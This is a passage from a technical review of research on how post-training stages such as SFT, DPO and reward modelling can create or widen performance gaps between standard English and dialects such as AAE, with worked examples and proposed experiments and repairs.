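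For longer texts, Nayeem and Rafiei built a broader measure, DiAlign. It breaks a text into runs of two to five words and compares how common each run is in American and British books, so it can detect differences such as "on the weekend" and "at the weekend". It correctly classified 93% of 1,500 short news passages as American or British. They suggest adapting it to Indian English with text from Indian news sites. Adapting it to AAE would be harder because edited books and newspapers contain little AAE. A team would probably have to count grammatical features instead and check a sample by hand, since detectors for some AAE features produce many false positives.

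The published figures also don't separate prompts from answers. A team auditing its own data should count the two separately, because the input hypothesis is about prompts and the output hypothesis is about answers.

Nayeem and Rafiei measured the loss of five models, before and after post-training, on pairs of short sentences such as "The word is color" and "The word is colour". They kept only pairs with equal numbers of tokens. The loss was higher on the British sentence in every model, and the gap was larger after post-training in all five. The gap grew least in Ministral, from 0.213 to 0.234 nats per token, and most in StableLM, from 0.210 to 0.400.

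Nayeem and Rafiei make clear that this comparison can't isolate a cause. Post-training may just have made the models more confident, which would widen the gap between any common word and any rarer one. Running the same test on pairs of common and rare words unrelated to region would help rule that out. Oddly, the British form also scored worse in every pair, in all ten models.

### A natural experiment with languages

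Other languages provide better evidence on whether coverage matters, because software can identify them far more reliably than dialects. Ryan and colleagues ran two language detectors on the demonstrations for Tülu 2 and UltraChat. Tülu 2's developers meant to build an English assistant, but 13.1% of the messages in their data were in other languages. Most of these came from the shared ChatGPT conversations. UltraChat was 99.9% English.

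Ryan and colleagues then tested the models in nine languages on TyDiQA, in which a model reads a short passage and copies out the words that answer a question. Tülu improved over its base model in six of the nine languages, while Zephyr, built on UltraChat, got significantly worse in six. Bengali was the clearest failure, with scores falling by 8.2% in Tülu and 9.7% in Zephyr. They found only 71 Bengali messages in the Tülu data, about 0.005% of the total (they print 0.000058%, which is the fraction mislabelled as a percentage), and none in UltraChat.

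These results fit the idea that a model improves in the languages included in its demonstrations, but Ryan and colleagues overreach in saying that the language mix explains them. Tülu and Zephyr have different base models, and their demonstrations also differ in topic, length and source. Llama 2 Chat lost the most on Bengali, 12.7%, but nobody outside Meta knows what was in its demonstrations.

Only four of the nine test languages, including English, were among the ten most common in the Tülu data. At least two of the six languages that improved must therefore have had fewer than 3,800 messages each, out of about 1.3 million. Either a few thousand examples are enough to improve performance in a language, or much of what the model learned from English carried over to other languages.

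On Belebele, a multiple-choice reading test, Tülu improved in all nine languages, including Bengali. Models trained almost entirely on English also improved in most languages, and no model got significantly worse in any. Fine-tuning evidently hadn't destroyed the models' ability to read Bengali, but the damage appeared when they had to write answers in it. This suggests that narrow demonstrations may harm a model's writing in a language more than its reading, though it is only a hint because the two tests differ in other ways.

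Tülu's gains on the reading test were largest in English, by far the most common language in its demonstrations. In the dialect results, too, every group improves, but the best-covered group improves most.

Yi's chat model gained more on Indian English than on US English. According to Ryan and colleagues, Yi's developers used instructions almost entirely in Chinese. The input hypothesis gives no reason to expect a large American advantage from such data, because Chinese prompts resemble American English about as little as they resemble Indian English. However, the gap between US and Nigerian English grew slightly, and one small model is weak evidence.

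Results for languages may not transfer to dialects. A sentence in AAE shares most of its words with the standard version, while a sentence in Bengali shares none with its English translation, so what a model learns in one dialect should carry over to another much more than it would between languages. The language count also groups every kind of English together, so Tülu's 1.15 million English messages could include plenty of Indian English or hardly any.

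### How fine-tuning can leave a group behind

There is a mathematical account of why coverage might matter. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) divide a model into two parts. The feature extractor *B* turns an input into a set of internal features, and the output layer *v* turns the features into an answer. In the simplest version, both parts are linear, and the training loss is the squared error on a set of inputs *X* with correct answers *Y*. The gradient for the feature extractor is then

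$$\nabla_B L=2v\,(XB^{\top}v-Y)^{\top}X$$

Because of the *X* at the end, every update to the features is a combination of the training inputs, so the features change only along directions that occur in the training data. If an input is at right angles to all the training inputs, its features don't change. The output layer adjusts to the changed features and no longer fits the unchanged ones. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion.

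Here is an invented example with two features. The model's output is

$$f(x)=v\,(b_1x_1+b_2x_2)$$

A standard English request is the input (1, 0), a dialect request is (0, 1), and the correct output is 1 for both. The base model has *v* = 0.5 and *b*₁ = *b*₂ = 1, so it outputs 0.5 for both and has the same error on each. The team then trains on standard requests only, in very small steps:

$$\frac{dv}{dt}\propto(1-vb_1)\,b_1,\qquad \frac{db_1}{dt}\propto(1-vb_1)\,v,\qquad \frac{db_2}{dt}=0$$

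These equations keep *v*² − *b*₁² at its starting value of −0.75. Training stops when *vb*₁ = 1, and solving the two conditions together gives *v* = 0.83 and *b*₁ = 1.20.

| | Before | After training everything | After training only *v* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *v* | 0.50 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| *b*₁ | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| *b*₂ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Error on standard requests | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Error on dialect requests | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0 |

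Full training helps both groups but opens a gap between them. Dialect users benefit from the increase in *v*, which both groups share, but not from the increase in *b*₁. The base model here performed equally well for both groups and well above any floor, so the gap is true amplification.

The last column illustrates the fix that Kumar and colleagues propose, which is to train the output layer first and then the rest of the model. With *v* already at 1, no error is left to distort the features. Adding dialect requests to the data also works. In this example, any share of them, however small, brings both errors to zero if training runs long enough, but a smaller share takes longer.

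Kumar and colleagues tested the idea on image classifiers. In one case, they trained on satellite images of North America and tested on images of Africa and Europe. In another, they trained on sketches of objects and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings. These are the average accuracies over all their datasets, in per cent:

| Training | Images like the training data | Different images |
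|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Output layer only | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Output layer first, then whole model | 85.7 | 68.9 |

In these experiments, the researchers changed the training method and kept the data fixed. They also measured how far the features moved on one dataset of animal pictures. As the theory predicts, features moved further for images like the training data than for different ones, but only about 13% further.

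The effect may be weaker in SFT. In the theory, it comes from an output layer that starts out random or at zero, as it does when someone adapts an image model to a new set of labels. A base language model's output layer has already been trained on trillions of tokens. If *v* starts at 0.9 in the example instead of 0.5, the dialect error after training is only 0.05.

The other reason is that the harm depends on how far the test data is from the training data. On the two test sets designed to closely copy the training images, training the whole model worked better than training only the output layer. Experiments on image classifiers can't show whether AAE is as close to standard English as those test sets are to the training images, or differs more, as paintings of the same objects would.

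### Intact features and tilted outputs

A later study of image classifiers, *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated* (Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), reached a more optimistic conclusion. It fine-tuned models on half of the object classes they could already recognize. On sketches and other artistic renditions, accuracy on the omitted classes fell from 23.8% to 3.5%, which looks like catastrophic forgetting.

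The fine-tuned model could still tell the missing classes apart. When it had to choose only among them, it did as well as before fine-tuning or better. When each image was instead assigned to the class with the most similar average features, fine-tuning raised accuracy on the missing classes from 32.5% to 50.5%, so the features had improved even for objects absent from the fine-tuning data. The model failed on these classes because its final scores were so biased towards the fine-tuned classes that it almost never chose any others.

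The remedy was to add the same constant γ to the score of every missing class:

$$\hat y=\arg\max_c\;\big(s_c(x)+\gamma\cdot\mathbb{1}[c\text{ is missing}]\big)$$

Here $s_c(x)$ is the model's score for class *c*. With the best constant, accuracy on the missing classes rose to 47.6%, twice its level before fine-tuning, while accuracy on the fine-tuned classes fell from 81.3% to 73.6%. Mai and colleagues chose that constant using the test data, so the result is an upper limit rather than a fair estimate. Two methods that didn't use the test data gave 30.5% and 54.0% on the missing classes, but the second reduced accuracy on the fine-tuned classes to 60.1%.

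The two image studies are consistent. Mai and colleagues derive nearly the same gradient as Kumar and colleagues and point out that an input's features change in proportion to its overlap with the training inputs. The classes missing from Mai and colleagues' training data still overlapped a lot with the training images, because sketches of trucks share a style with sketches of dogs. The features for trucks therefore improved along with those for dogs. Kumar and colleagues tested images in a new style, which overlapped less with the training images.

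In language, a missing class resembles a missing kind of answer, while a new style resembles a new way of phrasing the request. The calibration account therefore suits the output hypothesis better. It fits the evidence that OLMo 2 7B could still use AAE features. The model hardly ever used them by default, but it used them at more than half their natural rate when a system prompt asked for AAE.

Calibration is a weaker explanation for the gap in the word game. The correct answers to Nigerian and American games are the same kind of English word, so there is no missing class of answers whose scores a team could raise. Feature distortion could explain the gap, as could a weakness the base model already had.

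The right repair also depends on which account is correct. If the features are distorted, the team needs to add requests in the neglected variety to the demonstrations or change the features less during training. Adjusting the outputs afterwards would fail unless the adjustment depended on the variety of the request. In the invented example, multiplying every output by 1.2 corrects the answer for dialect requests but pushes the answer for standard requests to 1.2. If the outputs are only tilted, a suitable instruction or a small correction to the scores may be enough, without new demonstrations.

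A team can get some idea of which account applies before attempting either repair. It can freeze the fine-tuned model, train a small classifier on its internal features to pick the right answer from a list, and compare the classifier's accuracy on each variety, then repeat the test with the base model. If the classifier does equally well on both varieties but the model's own answers don't, the problem is in how the model turns its features into answers. If the classifier shows a gap that was absent in the base model, it is more likely that fine-tuning distorted the features.

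### Data or method

Even if the problem starts during SFT, the data might not be the cause, because SFT itself could narrow a model whatever the demonstrations contain. Separating the effect of the data from that of the method requires models that went through the same stages with different data, and the Olmo 3 family comes close. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares two of its branches, each trained with SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning in that order. The demonstrations for the Think branch were about 2.3 million answers with step-by-step reasoning, all from two teacher models. The Instruct branch used about 2.2 million answers without the reasoning, from a wider range of sources.

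The researchers had each checkpoint answer every prompt 16 times and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks:

| Branch | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |

Both branches used the same sequence of methods, but most of the loss in diversity came at SFT in one, while a large part of it came at DPO in the other. So the method alone doesn't determine where the narrowing happens. But both branches ended up with almost the same amount of diversity. Karouzos and colleagues infer that the data affects when diversity disappears and how suddenly, but perhaps not how much is left. A third group of models, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, kept 93%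 of the diversity. They were also much less accurate, solving at most 61% of school maths problems, compared with 93% for Think.

The comparison is confounded because Instruct's SFT started from the Think model's SFT checkpoint. Its figure of −38 therefore includes a recovery from −62, which could come from the broader data or just from further training on something different. The paper's abstract says that data composition determines the collapse, which is a stronger claim than this design can support. In the discussion, the researchers more carefully say that data composition and the collapse vary together, and they call for direct tests.

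Answers can also vary in meaning without varying in dialect. A model could give 16 very different answers, all in standard American English. One kind of diversity can even rise while another falls. On a story-writing task, the Think model's wording was more varied than the base model's, but its stories were more alike.

In Olmo 3, DPO removed much of the diversity that the broader demonstrations had left in the model. If the same happens with dialect, a team that adds dialect answers to its demonstrations could see an improvement after SFT and then lose it in preference tuning.

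*Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Klypa and Cherednichenko, 2026) keeps the demonstrations fixed and changes the loss instead. It attributes the narrowing to the model neglecting rare patterns in the demonstrations and forgetting what it knew from base training. One of the losses it tests, focal loss, multiplies the usual loss by $(1-p)^\gamma$, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. With γ = 1, a token that the model gave a 10% chance has almost six times as much weight relative to one at 90% as it does under the usual loss.

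Klypa and Cherednichenko combined this weighting with a second change meant to reduce forgetting. They report that the new loss gave more varied answers of similar quality on several models, so the same demonstrations can narrow a model more or less depending on the loss. They didn't test any dialects, but the distinction between neglect and forgetting is useful there. Heavier weighting might help a variety with a few hundred demonstrations, but it can't help one with none, where the only hope is to preserve what the base model knew.

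### The missing experiment

The evidence that narrow demonstrations cause dialect gaps is correlational. The audit shows that the data leans American, and the language results show that coverage and improvement tend to go together, but in both cases the models also differ in many other ways. The controlled experiments on feature distortion and calibration used image classifiers, and the one on loss functions measured general diversity rather than dialect gaps.

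None of these studies fine-tuned one base model several times while changing only the mix of dialects. *DiaLLM* comes closer because its fine-tuned models start from the same model, but the two datasets used to train them may differ in more than dialect.

The missing experiment isn't especially difficult for a team that can already run SFT. It would take one set of demonstrations and make four versions, with the same content and the same number of training steps:

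| | Answers in standard English | Some answers in the dialect |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompts in standard English** | Version 1 | Version 2 |
| **Some prompts in the dialect** | Version 3 | Version 4 |

If the input hypothesis is right, adding dialect prompts should shrink the accuracy gap even when the answers stay in standard English. If the output hypothesis is right, the variety the model replies in should depend mainly on the demonstration answers. A fifth version with some prompts in informal standard English would show whether any benefit comes from dialect or just from less formal writing. Speakers of the dialect should write or at least correct the dialect versions, and the team should train on each version with several random seeds, because a difference of two or three points could easily be due to chance.

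## Looking for the cause in preference data and reward models

Preference tuning changed the scores in the word game much less than SFT did, but it also affected the replies, for example by making models less likely to use British spelling with British users. The usual explanation for such effects is the preferences of the judges who compare answers. If the judges tend to reject answers that contain AAE, the reward model learns to give such answers low scores, and reinforcement learning then teaches the chat model to avoid them. DPO trains the chat model directly on the judges' choices.

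This explanation fails if the judges don't care about dialect, if the reward model doesn't learn their bias, or if the chat model doesn't learn it from the reward model. Most of the research is on reward models, because anyone can download one and score texts with it.

### What the judges see

Human judges may be part of the cause. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) cites work on toxicity labels by Maarten Sap and colleagues, which found that tweets in AAE are labelled offensive more often than other tweets. But developers seldom reveal who their judges are. Ryan and colleagues note that OpenAI described its judges for InstructGPT, who were mostly English speakers from the United States and Southeast Asia, but that most creators of human-written preference data since then have not described theirs. GPT-4, rather than people, judged answers for three of the four chat models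 in the word game.

A judge can only reject dialect that appears in the answers, and very little does. Kou and colleagues searched the prompts in two public sets of preference data for features of AAE and Singlish. They found at least one feature in 0.81% of the prompts for OLMo 2 7B and 0.64% of those for Tülu 3 8B. These figures are probably too high. When a language model checked eight of the matches, at most two were dialect, and the rest were false matches such as the words "or not" in an answer template. But the search may also have missed some dialect, because it left out common features such as the missing "is".

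Detectable AAE is also rare in real conversations with ChatGPT. Kou and colleagues estimate, from a checked sample of matches, that about 0.12% of opening messages in English contain one of the AAE features they looked for. This may be partly because speakers avoid it. Mire and colleagues mention interviews in which AAE speakers described switching to standard English in advance to get better results from language technology.

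For prompts that seemed to contain AAE, Kou and colleagues compared the answers the judges chose with the ones they rejected. In 87% of the pairs, the two answers had the same density of AAE features, and the average difference was too small to distinguish from zero. So these datasets show no sign that judges rejected answers for containing AAE. The judges could still have been worse at picking the better answer when the question was in AAE, but there were so few of these questions that such mistakes could hardly have affected the model much.

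A reward model trained on almost no AAE may score it badly even without learning a bias from the judges. Mire and colleagues suggest that this partly explains their results.

### Reward models and rewritten answers

Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models on RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. They removed the programming questions, which left 1,843 items. They then rewrote every prompt and both answers in AAE using two sets of rules, one that changes grammar and one that changes spelling to suggest pronunciation. A reward model gets an item right if it scores the better answer higher.

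All 17 models did worse on the AAE versions, by 1 to 7 percentage points, and the drop was significant for 12 of them. Average accuracy fell from about 78% to 74%. In one item, a model gave the higher score to a refusal when the user asked "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" When the question was changed to "What my partner iPhone PIN?" and the answers were also rewritten, the same model gave the higher score to the answer that listed the PIN as 1234.

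Some of the 4-point drop may have little to do with dialect. The spelling rules turned "upload" into "uploat" in one answer. In an earlier study, AAE-speaking linguistics students gave texts rewritten by these rules only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness, though 4.69 for preserving the meaning. Mire and colleagues didn't include a version with random misspellings, so we can't tell how much of the drop comes from unfamiliar spelling alone. They also assume that the better answer remains better after rewriting.

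They then compared the scores of matching texts in the two varieties. The table gives the effect size, the average difference in score divided by a standard deviation. A positive number means the reward model favoured standard English. The last column counts only significant differences.

| Texts compared | Effect size across the 17 models | Models favouring each variety |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench answers, rewritten by rule | 0.44 to 1.03 | Standard 17, AAE 0 |
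| Human-written tweets and speech | −0.65 to 0.34 | Standard 6, AAE 9 |
| Two answers to an AAE prompt, rewritten by rule | 0.34 to 0.85 | Standard 17, AAE 0 |
| Two answers to a standard prompt, rewritten by rule | 0.39 to 0.96 | Standard 17, AAE 0 |

The result for human-written texts is a serious problem for the claim that reward models are generally biased against AAE. In these 2,365 pairs, AAE speakers wrote the AAE text and a person wrote the standard version, and more models favoured AAE than favoured standard English. But tweets aren't answers to anything, so Mire and colleagues gave the reward models an empty prompt, and nobody knows what a score means in that case. Neither test closely imitates training, where the answers are long, come from a chat model and reply to a real question. A test that uses answers written or corrected by AAE speakers is still missing.

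The last two rows test whether reward models reward a chat model for matching its user's variety of English. If they did, they would score the AAE answer higher when the prompt was in AAE, or at least prefer the standard answer by much less. But the average effect size in favour of the standard answer was 0.57 for AAE prompts and 0.62 for standard ones, so the user's variety made almost no difference. Reinforcement learning with such a reward model would steer the conversation towards standard English whichever variety the user wrote in. This test also relies on the rule-written answers, so part of the effect may come from reward models giving odd text lower scores.

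### The same answer to two versions of a question

Yang tested ten newer reward models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and got much less consistent results. For each ReDial problem, the reward model scored the same correct answer twice, once after the standard version of the question and once after the AAE version.

For eight of the ten models, the two scores differed significantly on average, but the direction depended on the task. Answers to programming problems scored higher after the standard question (by 0.43), and answers to planning problems scored higher after the AAE question (by 0.14). Logic answers scored slightly higher after the AAE question, and maths answers showed no significant difference. These effects were all small, at most 0.25 standard deviations. One developer had built a reward model on the base version of Llama 8B and another on the instruction-tuned version. The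 first scored answers higher after standard questions, by 0.41, and the second scored them higher after AAE questions, by 0.19.

Yang also gave the reward models the prompt "What, in one word or subword, is the greatest thing ever?" and used them to score single tokens as replies. Tokens found only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored higher on average than tokens found only in the standard ones, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". This is weak evidence about dialect, because many of the texts were maths problems, which put words like "Calculate" on the standard list, and "Calculate" is a strange answer to that question in any variety.

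The two studies can both be right, because Mire and colleagues changed the dialect of the answers, while Yang changed only the dialect of the question. A reward model can strongly favor answers in standard English without its scores depending consistently on the variety of the question. The results for rewritten answers and single tokens are also compatible, because a model may score "lil" highly on its own but give a low score to a long answer full of altered grammar and spelling.

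Since preference data only determines how a reward model ranks answers to the same prompt, the differences Yang measured between prompts may also be accidents that don't affect training at all. Here are two invented reward models:

| | Standard question: right answer, wrong answer | AAE question: right answer, wrong answer | Difference Yang would measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3 and 1 | 2 and 0 | 1 |
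| Model B | 3 and 1 | 3 and 2.5 | 0 |

Model A scores the right answer two points higher than the wrong one in both cases, so the chat model would learn equally well from both questions, even though Model A looks biased against AAE. With Model B, a chat model would learn much less from the AAE question, because the predicted chance that the right answer is preferred falls from 0.88 to 0.62, although the model looks fair. The scores in the first row would only cause trouble if a developer compared them across prompts, for instance by keeping all training examples that score above 2.5.

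Neither study tested the situation most likely to occur in practice, where the question is in AAE and both candidate answers are in standard English. A chat model that has been through SFT normally answers AAE questions in standard English, so the reward model rarely scores AAE answers and its bias against them hardly matters. Accuracy depends on whether it still ranks the right answer above the wrong one. A team can test this by rewriting only the questions in a test like RewardBench into AAE, preferably with the help of AAE speakers, and checking how often the ranking of the answers changes.

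### From the reward model to the chat model

A language model trained with a biased reward model does not necessarily acquire its bias. Ryan and colleagues give an example from Starling, one of the chat models in the word game. They collected 554 questions about countries from Reddit, such as "Which country has the best flag?", and used Starling's reward model to score answers naming each of 181 countries. It ranked the United States above every other country except Morocco. For 21 countries, its ranking closely matched how favourably Americans rated them in Gallup polls (rank correlation 0.93 for the 2017 poll and 0.85 for 2023).

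Starling, the chat model trained with this reward model, did not share its preferences. When Ryan and colleagues ranked the countries by the probability Starling assigned to each answer, the ranking had little in common with the reward model's. It closely resembled the rankings from Mistral, Starling's base model, and from other chat models built on Mistral. Ryan and colleagues conclude that a reward model doesn't shape a chat model's preferences on subjects that never come up in training.

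If that is true of dialect, the bias that Mire and colleagues found may do little harm, since AAE rarely comes up either. But opinions about countries are a rather distant comparison. A chat model doesn't need to rank countries when it learns to answer maths questions, but it uses grammar and spelling in every reply. A preference for formal, edited English could therefore affect training on any subject.

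The comparison also can't detect small changes. The probability of "Western Sahara" in a sentence depends heavily on how often people write about Western Sahara, which the model learned in base training. Preference tuning could have made that answer slightly less likely without noticeably changing the ranking. Testing this would require comparing each answer's probability before and after preference tuning, as Kou and colleagues did for dialect.

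### What an update favours

Kou and colleagues measured whether a training stage makes a model more or less inclined to match its user. They took the SFT model's reply to a standard English request and used rules to write a second version in the user's variety, with "who keep" for "who keeps", for example. They then compared the log-ratios $\hat r$ of the two replies, meaning the change in log-probability per token across the stage. The matching bonus for a variety *v* is

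$$MB_v=\big[\hat r(x_v,y_v)-\hat r(x_v,y_{\text{std}})\big]-\big[\hat r(x_{\text{std}},y_v)-\hat r(x_{\text{std}},y_{\text{std}})\big]$$

Here $x_v$ is the request in the variety, $x_{\text{std}}$ is the standard request, and $y_v$ and $y_{\text{std}}$ are the two replies. Suppose DPO produced these changes, in nats per token:

| Invented example | Reply with "who keep" | Reply with "who keeps" | Difference |
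|---|---|---|---|
| Request in AAE | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.03 |
| Request in standard English | 0.03 | 0.04 | −0.01 |

The matching bonus is −0.03 − (−0.01) = −0.02. Both replies have become more likely, but the AAE reply has gained less, and the gap is larger when the user writes in AAE. Subtracting the second row matters because training may make AAE less likely for everyone. If it did so equally for both users, the bonus would be zero.

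DPO's bonus for AAE was negative in nine of the ten model families. The table gives the bonus for five of them, in nats per token. The contrast in the last two columns is the average bonus for British and Australian spelling minus the average for AAE and Singlish.

| Model | AAE | Singlish | British spelling | Contrast | Adjusted contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.018 | −0.007 | 0.002 | 0.014 | 0.027 |
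| OLMo 3 7B | −0.026 | −0.025 | −0.014 | 0.010 | 0.018 |
| Tülu 3 8B | −0.018 | −0.023 | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.027 |
| Zephyr | −0.014 | −0.009 | about 0 | 0.012 | 0.009 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.020 | 0.071 | 0.017 | −0.031 | 0.012 |

A bonus of −0.018 per token adds up to −1.8 over a 100-token reply. Compared with the standard English user, the AAE user's odds of getting the matching reply instead of the standard one fall by a factor of about six. Those odds were already tiny, so no user would notice. Results for OLMo 3 7B also show that "favouring" British spelling can just mean discouraging it less.

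Unlike the others, OLMo 2 32B favours matching every variety, Singlish most of all. Kou and colleagues explain that its DPO stage strongly raised the probability of replies to which the SFT model had given low probability, and the Singlish and AAE replies had the lowest. They therefore adjusted the contrast for each reply's prior probability and length. After adjustment, the contrast is positive in all ten families, with a pooled value of 0.020 (95% interval 0.014 to 0.027). Size doesn't seem to explain the reversal, because OLMo 3.1 32B behaves like the smaller models.

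The unadjusted contrast measures what DPO did to these replies, while the adjusted one estimates what it would have done if all the replies had been equally likely and equally long. The unadjusted figure is more relevant to a team that cares about what its model will write, but it is weaker when pooled (0.011, with an interval that starts at zero).

Kou and colleagues added the adjusted analysis after registering their plans. The planned analysis gave a pooled effect of 0.006, with an interval from −0.030 to 0.041. This interval is much wider because the planned analysis treats the four varieties as a sample of all the varieties one might test, and four is a very small sample. The narrow interval from the adjusted analysis is good evidence about these four varieties, but it doesn't establish that DPO favours prestigious varieties in general.

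As with the convergence ratios, this contrast can't separate the effect of prestige from that of feature type, because it compares spelling with grammar and vocabulary. Kou and colleagues have some evidence that feature type isn't the whole explanation. Singlish particles such as "lah" and British spelling both leave the grammar unchanged, yet they had opposite signs in seven of the ten families. But adding a word is a bigger change than respelling one. A better test would compare a prestigious and a stigmatized variety that differ from the standard in similar ways.

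The SFT results make it harder to attribute the wider gap to the judges. SFT doesn't involve comparing answers, yet in OLMo 2 7B the unadjusted contrast was 0.032 from the base model to SFT and 0.014 at DPO. RLVR changed very little. Since the preference data contains so little dialect, with almost no difference between chosen and rejected answers, the model can't have learned much about AAE directly from it during DPO. The general style of the training answers is a more plausible source, if both SFT and DPO reward polished, edited prose. No experiment has tested this yet.

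### Human feedback and covert prejudice

Developers also use human feedback to make models less prejudiced. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* tested whether this reduces prejudice triggered by dialect. It embedded tweets in prompts such as "A person who says '…' tends to be" and compared how probable the model found words like "lazy" and "brilliant" when the tweet was in AAE and when it was in standard English. These prompts measure covert prejudice because they never mention race. To measure overt prejudice, the paper used prompts that named African Americans.

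The study compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. On a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive), the average rating of the words most strongly linked to African Americans changed as follows:

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overt (prompt names the group) | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Covert (prompt contains AAE) | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The overt associations changed from words like "aggressive" and "lazy" in GPT-3 to words like "brilliant" and "passionate" in GPT-3.5. The covert ones stayed negative, with "lazy" and "dirty" among the top five for both models. But the covert comparison seems to rest on only nine measurements per model, so the data are consistent with an improvement of about half a point or a somewhat smaller deterioration. GPT-3.5 also differed from GPT-3 in ways other than human feedback.

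In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Bafghi and colleagues (2025) ran a better controlled test by training the models themselves. They started from Llama 3 8B and applied three kinds of preference tuning, using Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless answers: DPO, the related method ORPO, and RLOO, a form of reinforcement learning. None of the methods changed the covert associations much. The results were similar with Mistral as the base model, with two other preference datasets and with three times as much training. The overt associations changed more easily, but the words most strongly linked to African Americans were still unfavourable on average.

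The covert pattern differed from the one in the earlier study. Llama 3 linked both very negative and very positive traits with AAE, and neutral ones with standard English. In the test with matching tweets, DPO raised the scores for AAE by 0.175 on average, with a spread of 0.031 between traits. Nearly all the words became more strongly linked with AAE by about the same amount, so "lazy" hardly moved relative to "brilliant".

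When SFT came before DPO, the associations shifted even less. Barnhart and colleagues take this to mean that SFT makes a model's biases more rigid. They also had GPT-3.5 Turbo translate the preference data into AAE and trained one model only on the translated data. Its associations shifted further towards AAE, but the overall pattern stayed the same.

In the RLOO experiment, the chat model was trained with OffsetBias-RM-8B, one of the 17 reward models in *Rejected Dialects* and one of the few that favoured standard English in both the rule-written and the human-written pairs. The training still left the covert associations largely unchanged. This fits the Starling result, but the experiment didn't measure whether the chat model became less accurate for AAE speakers or less willing to write AAE, which would be more direct effects of a preference for standard English.

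To find out whether its preference tuning changed covert prejudice, a team should run the matched tweets through the checkpoints from before and after the tuning. A test that names racial groups could show a large improvement even if the judgements triggered by dialect stay the same.

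## Choosing and testing a repair

A team that knows where a gap opened still has to choose what to change. The repairs that take the least work change the prompt or adjust the model's internal states while it generates text, without any retraining. Repairs that change the training take more work the earlier the change comes. New preference pairs require another round of preference tuning, new demonstrations require repeating SFT and every stage after it, and extra base training requires repeating all of post-training.

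The repair also has to fit the measure that showed the gap. Training a model to reply in Egyptian Arabic, for example, won't necessarily help it solve maths problems written in Egyptian Arabic. Most of the repairs researchers have tested aim to change which language variety the model replies in, and we know much less about how to close a gap in accuracy.

### Changing the prompt

If a model can write a dialect but tends not to, a few examples in the prompt may be enough. Robinson and colleagues gave Command-R+ five example requests with dialect answers before each new request. Its ADI2 score, which measures how well a reply fits the intended dialect, rose in every task and genre. They tested this only on Command-R+, which was one of the weaker models at replying in the user's dialect, so a better model might gain less.

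The examples have to be in the user's dialect, so the system must know which dialect that is. *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 17 models could identify nine national varieties of English from conversations, and even the best were right only about 70% of the time. Claude Opus 4.1 recognized Canadian English in 33% of cases and mistook it for American English in 31%. Letting users pick their variety avoids this problem.

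An obvious way to try to narrow an accuracy gap is to prompt the model to translate the question into standard English first. Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) tested this on the ReDial reasoning problems in *One Language, Many Gaps*. The prompt generally raised scores on the AAE versions, but they stayed below the same models' scores on the standard English versions without it. Replies also tended to get longer, especially from GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so an AAE speaker who pays by the token could pay more and still get less accurate answers.

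Some failures came from the translation itself. One AAE problem asked how many years were between James and his cousin, and GPT-4o turned this into a question about the cousin's age. In other cases it set up a formula such as "30x + 255" and never worked out the answer. Scores also generally rose on the standard versions, which needed no translation, so part of the benefit may come from writing something down before answering.

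Lin and colleagues also told the models to reason step by step, with very different effects. These are the percentages solved:

| Model | Standard, plain prompt | AAE, plain prompt | Standard, step by step | AAE, step by step | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.2 | 71.6 | 82.6 | 78.4 | 11.6 to 4.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.3 | 59.9 | 75.9 | 71.1 | 6.4 to 4.9 |
| GPT-4 | 67.8 | 61.2 | 70.6 | 59.0 | 6.7 to 11.5 |
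| Average of 11 models | 54.6 | 47.3 | 57.4 | 50.4 | 7.3 to 7.0 |

For GPT-4o, adding one line to the prompt removed more than half of the gap, almost entirely by improving the AAE score. For GPT-4, the same line widened the gap. These models are all old now, but testing a prompt takes so little effort that a team should try several on its own model before considering any training.

### Steering the model's internal states

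As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Vector steering adds a fixed list of numbers to the activations of one layer while the model writes. To find that list for a dialect, researchers take *N* pairs of sentences with the same meaning, one in the dialect and one in the standard variety, and average the difference between their activations *h*:

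$$v=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h(s_i^{\text{dialect}})-h(s_i^{\text{standard}})\big),\qquad h_{\text{new}}=h+\alpha v$$

The number α sets the steering strength. The method doesn't change the model's parameters, so a team can switch it on for one user and off for the next. But it requires access to the model's internals, which only the developers have for most commercial models.

Elozeiri, Abassy and colleagues (2026), in *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?*, tested this on two chat models built for Arabic. They compared it with neuron steering, which turns up a small set of individual units that respond to the dialect, and with a plain instruction to answer in the dialect. These are the ADI2 scores for requests written in dialect:

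| Model and dialect | No repair | Instruction | Neuron steering | Vector steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B, Egyptian | 0.306 | 0.631 | 0.468 | 0.512 |
| ALLaM 7B, Moroccan | 0.168 | 0.518 | 0.308 | 0.310 |
| Fanar 9B, Egyptian | 0.018 | 0.383 | 0.119 | 0.384 |
| Fanar 9B, Moroccan | 0.025 | 0.345 | 0.070 | 0.410 |

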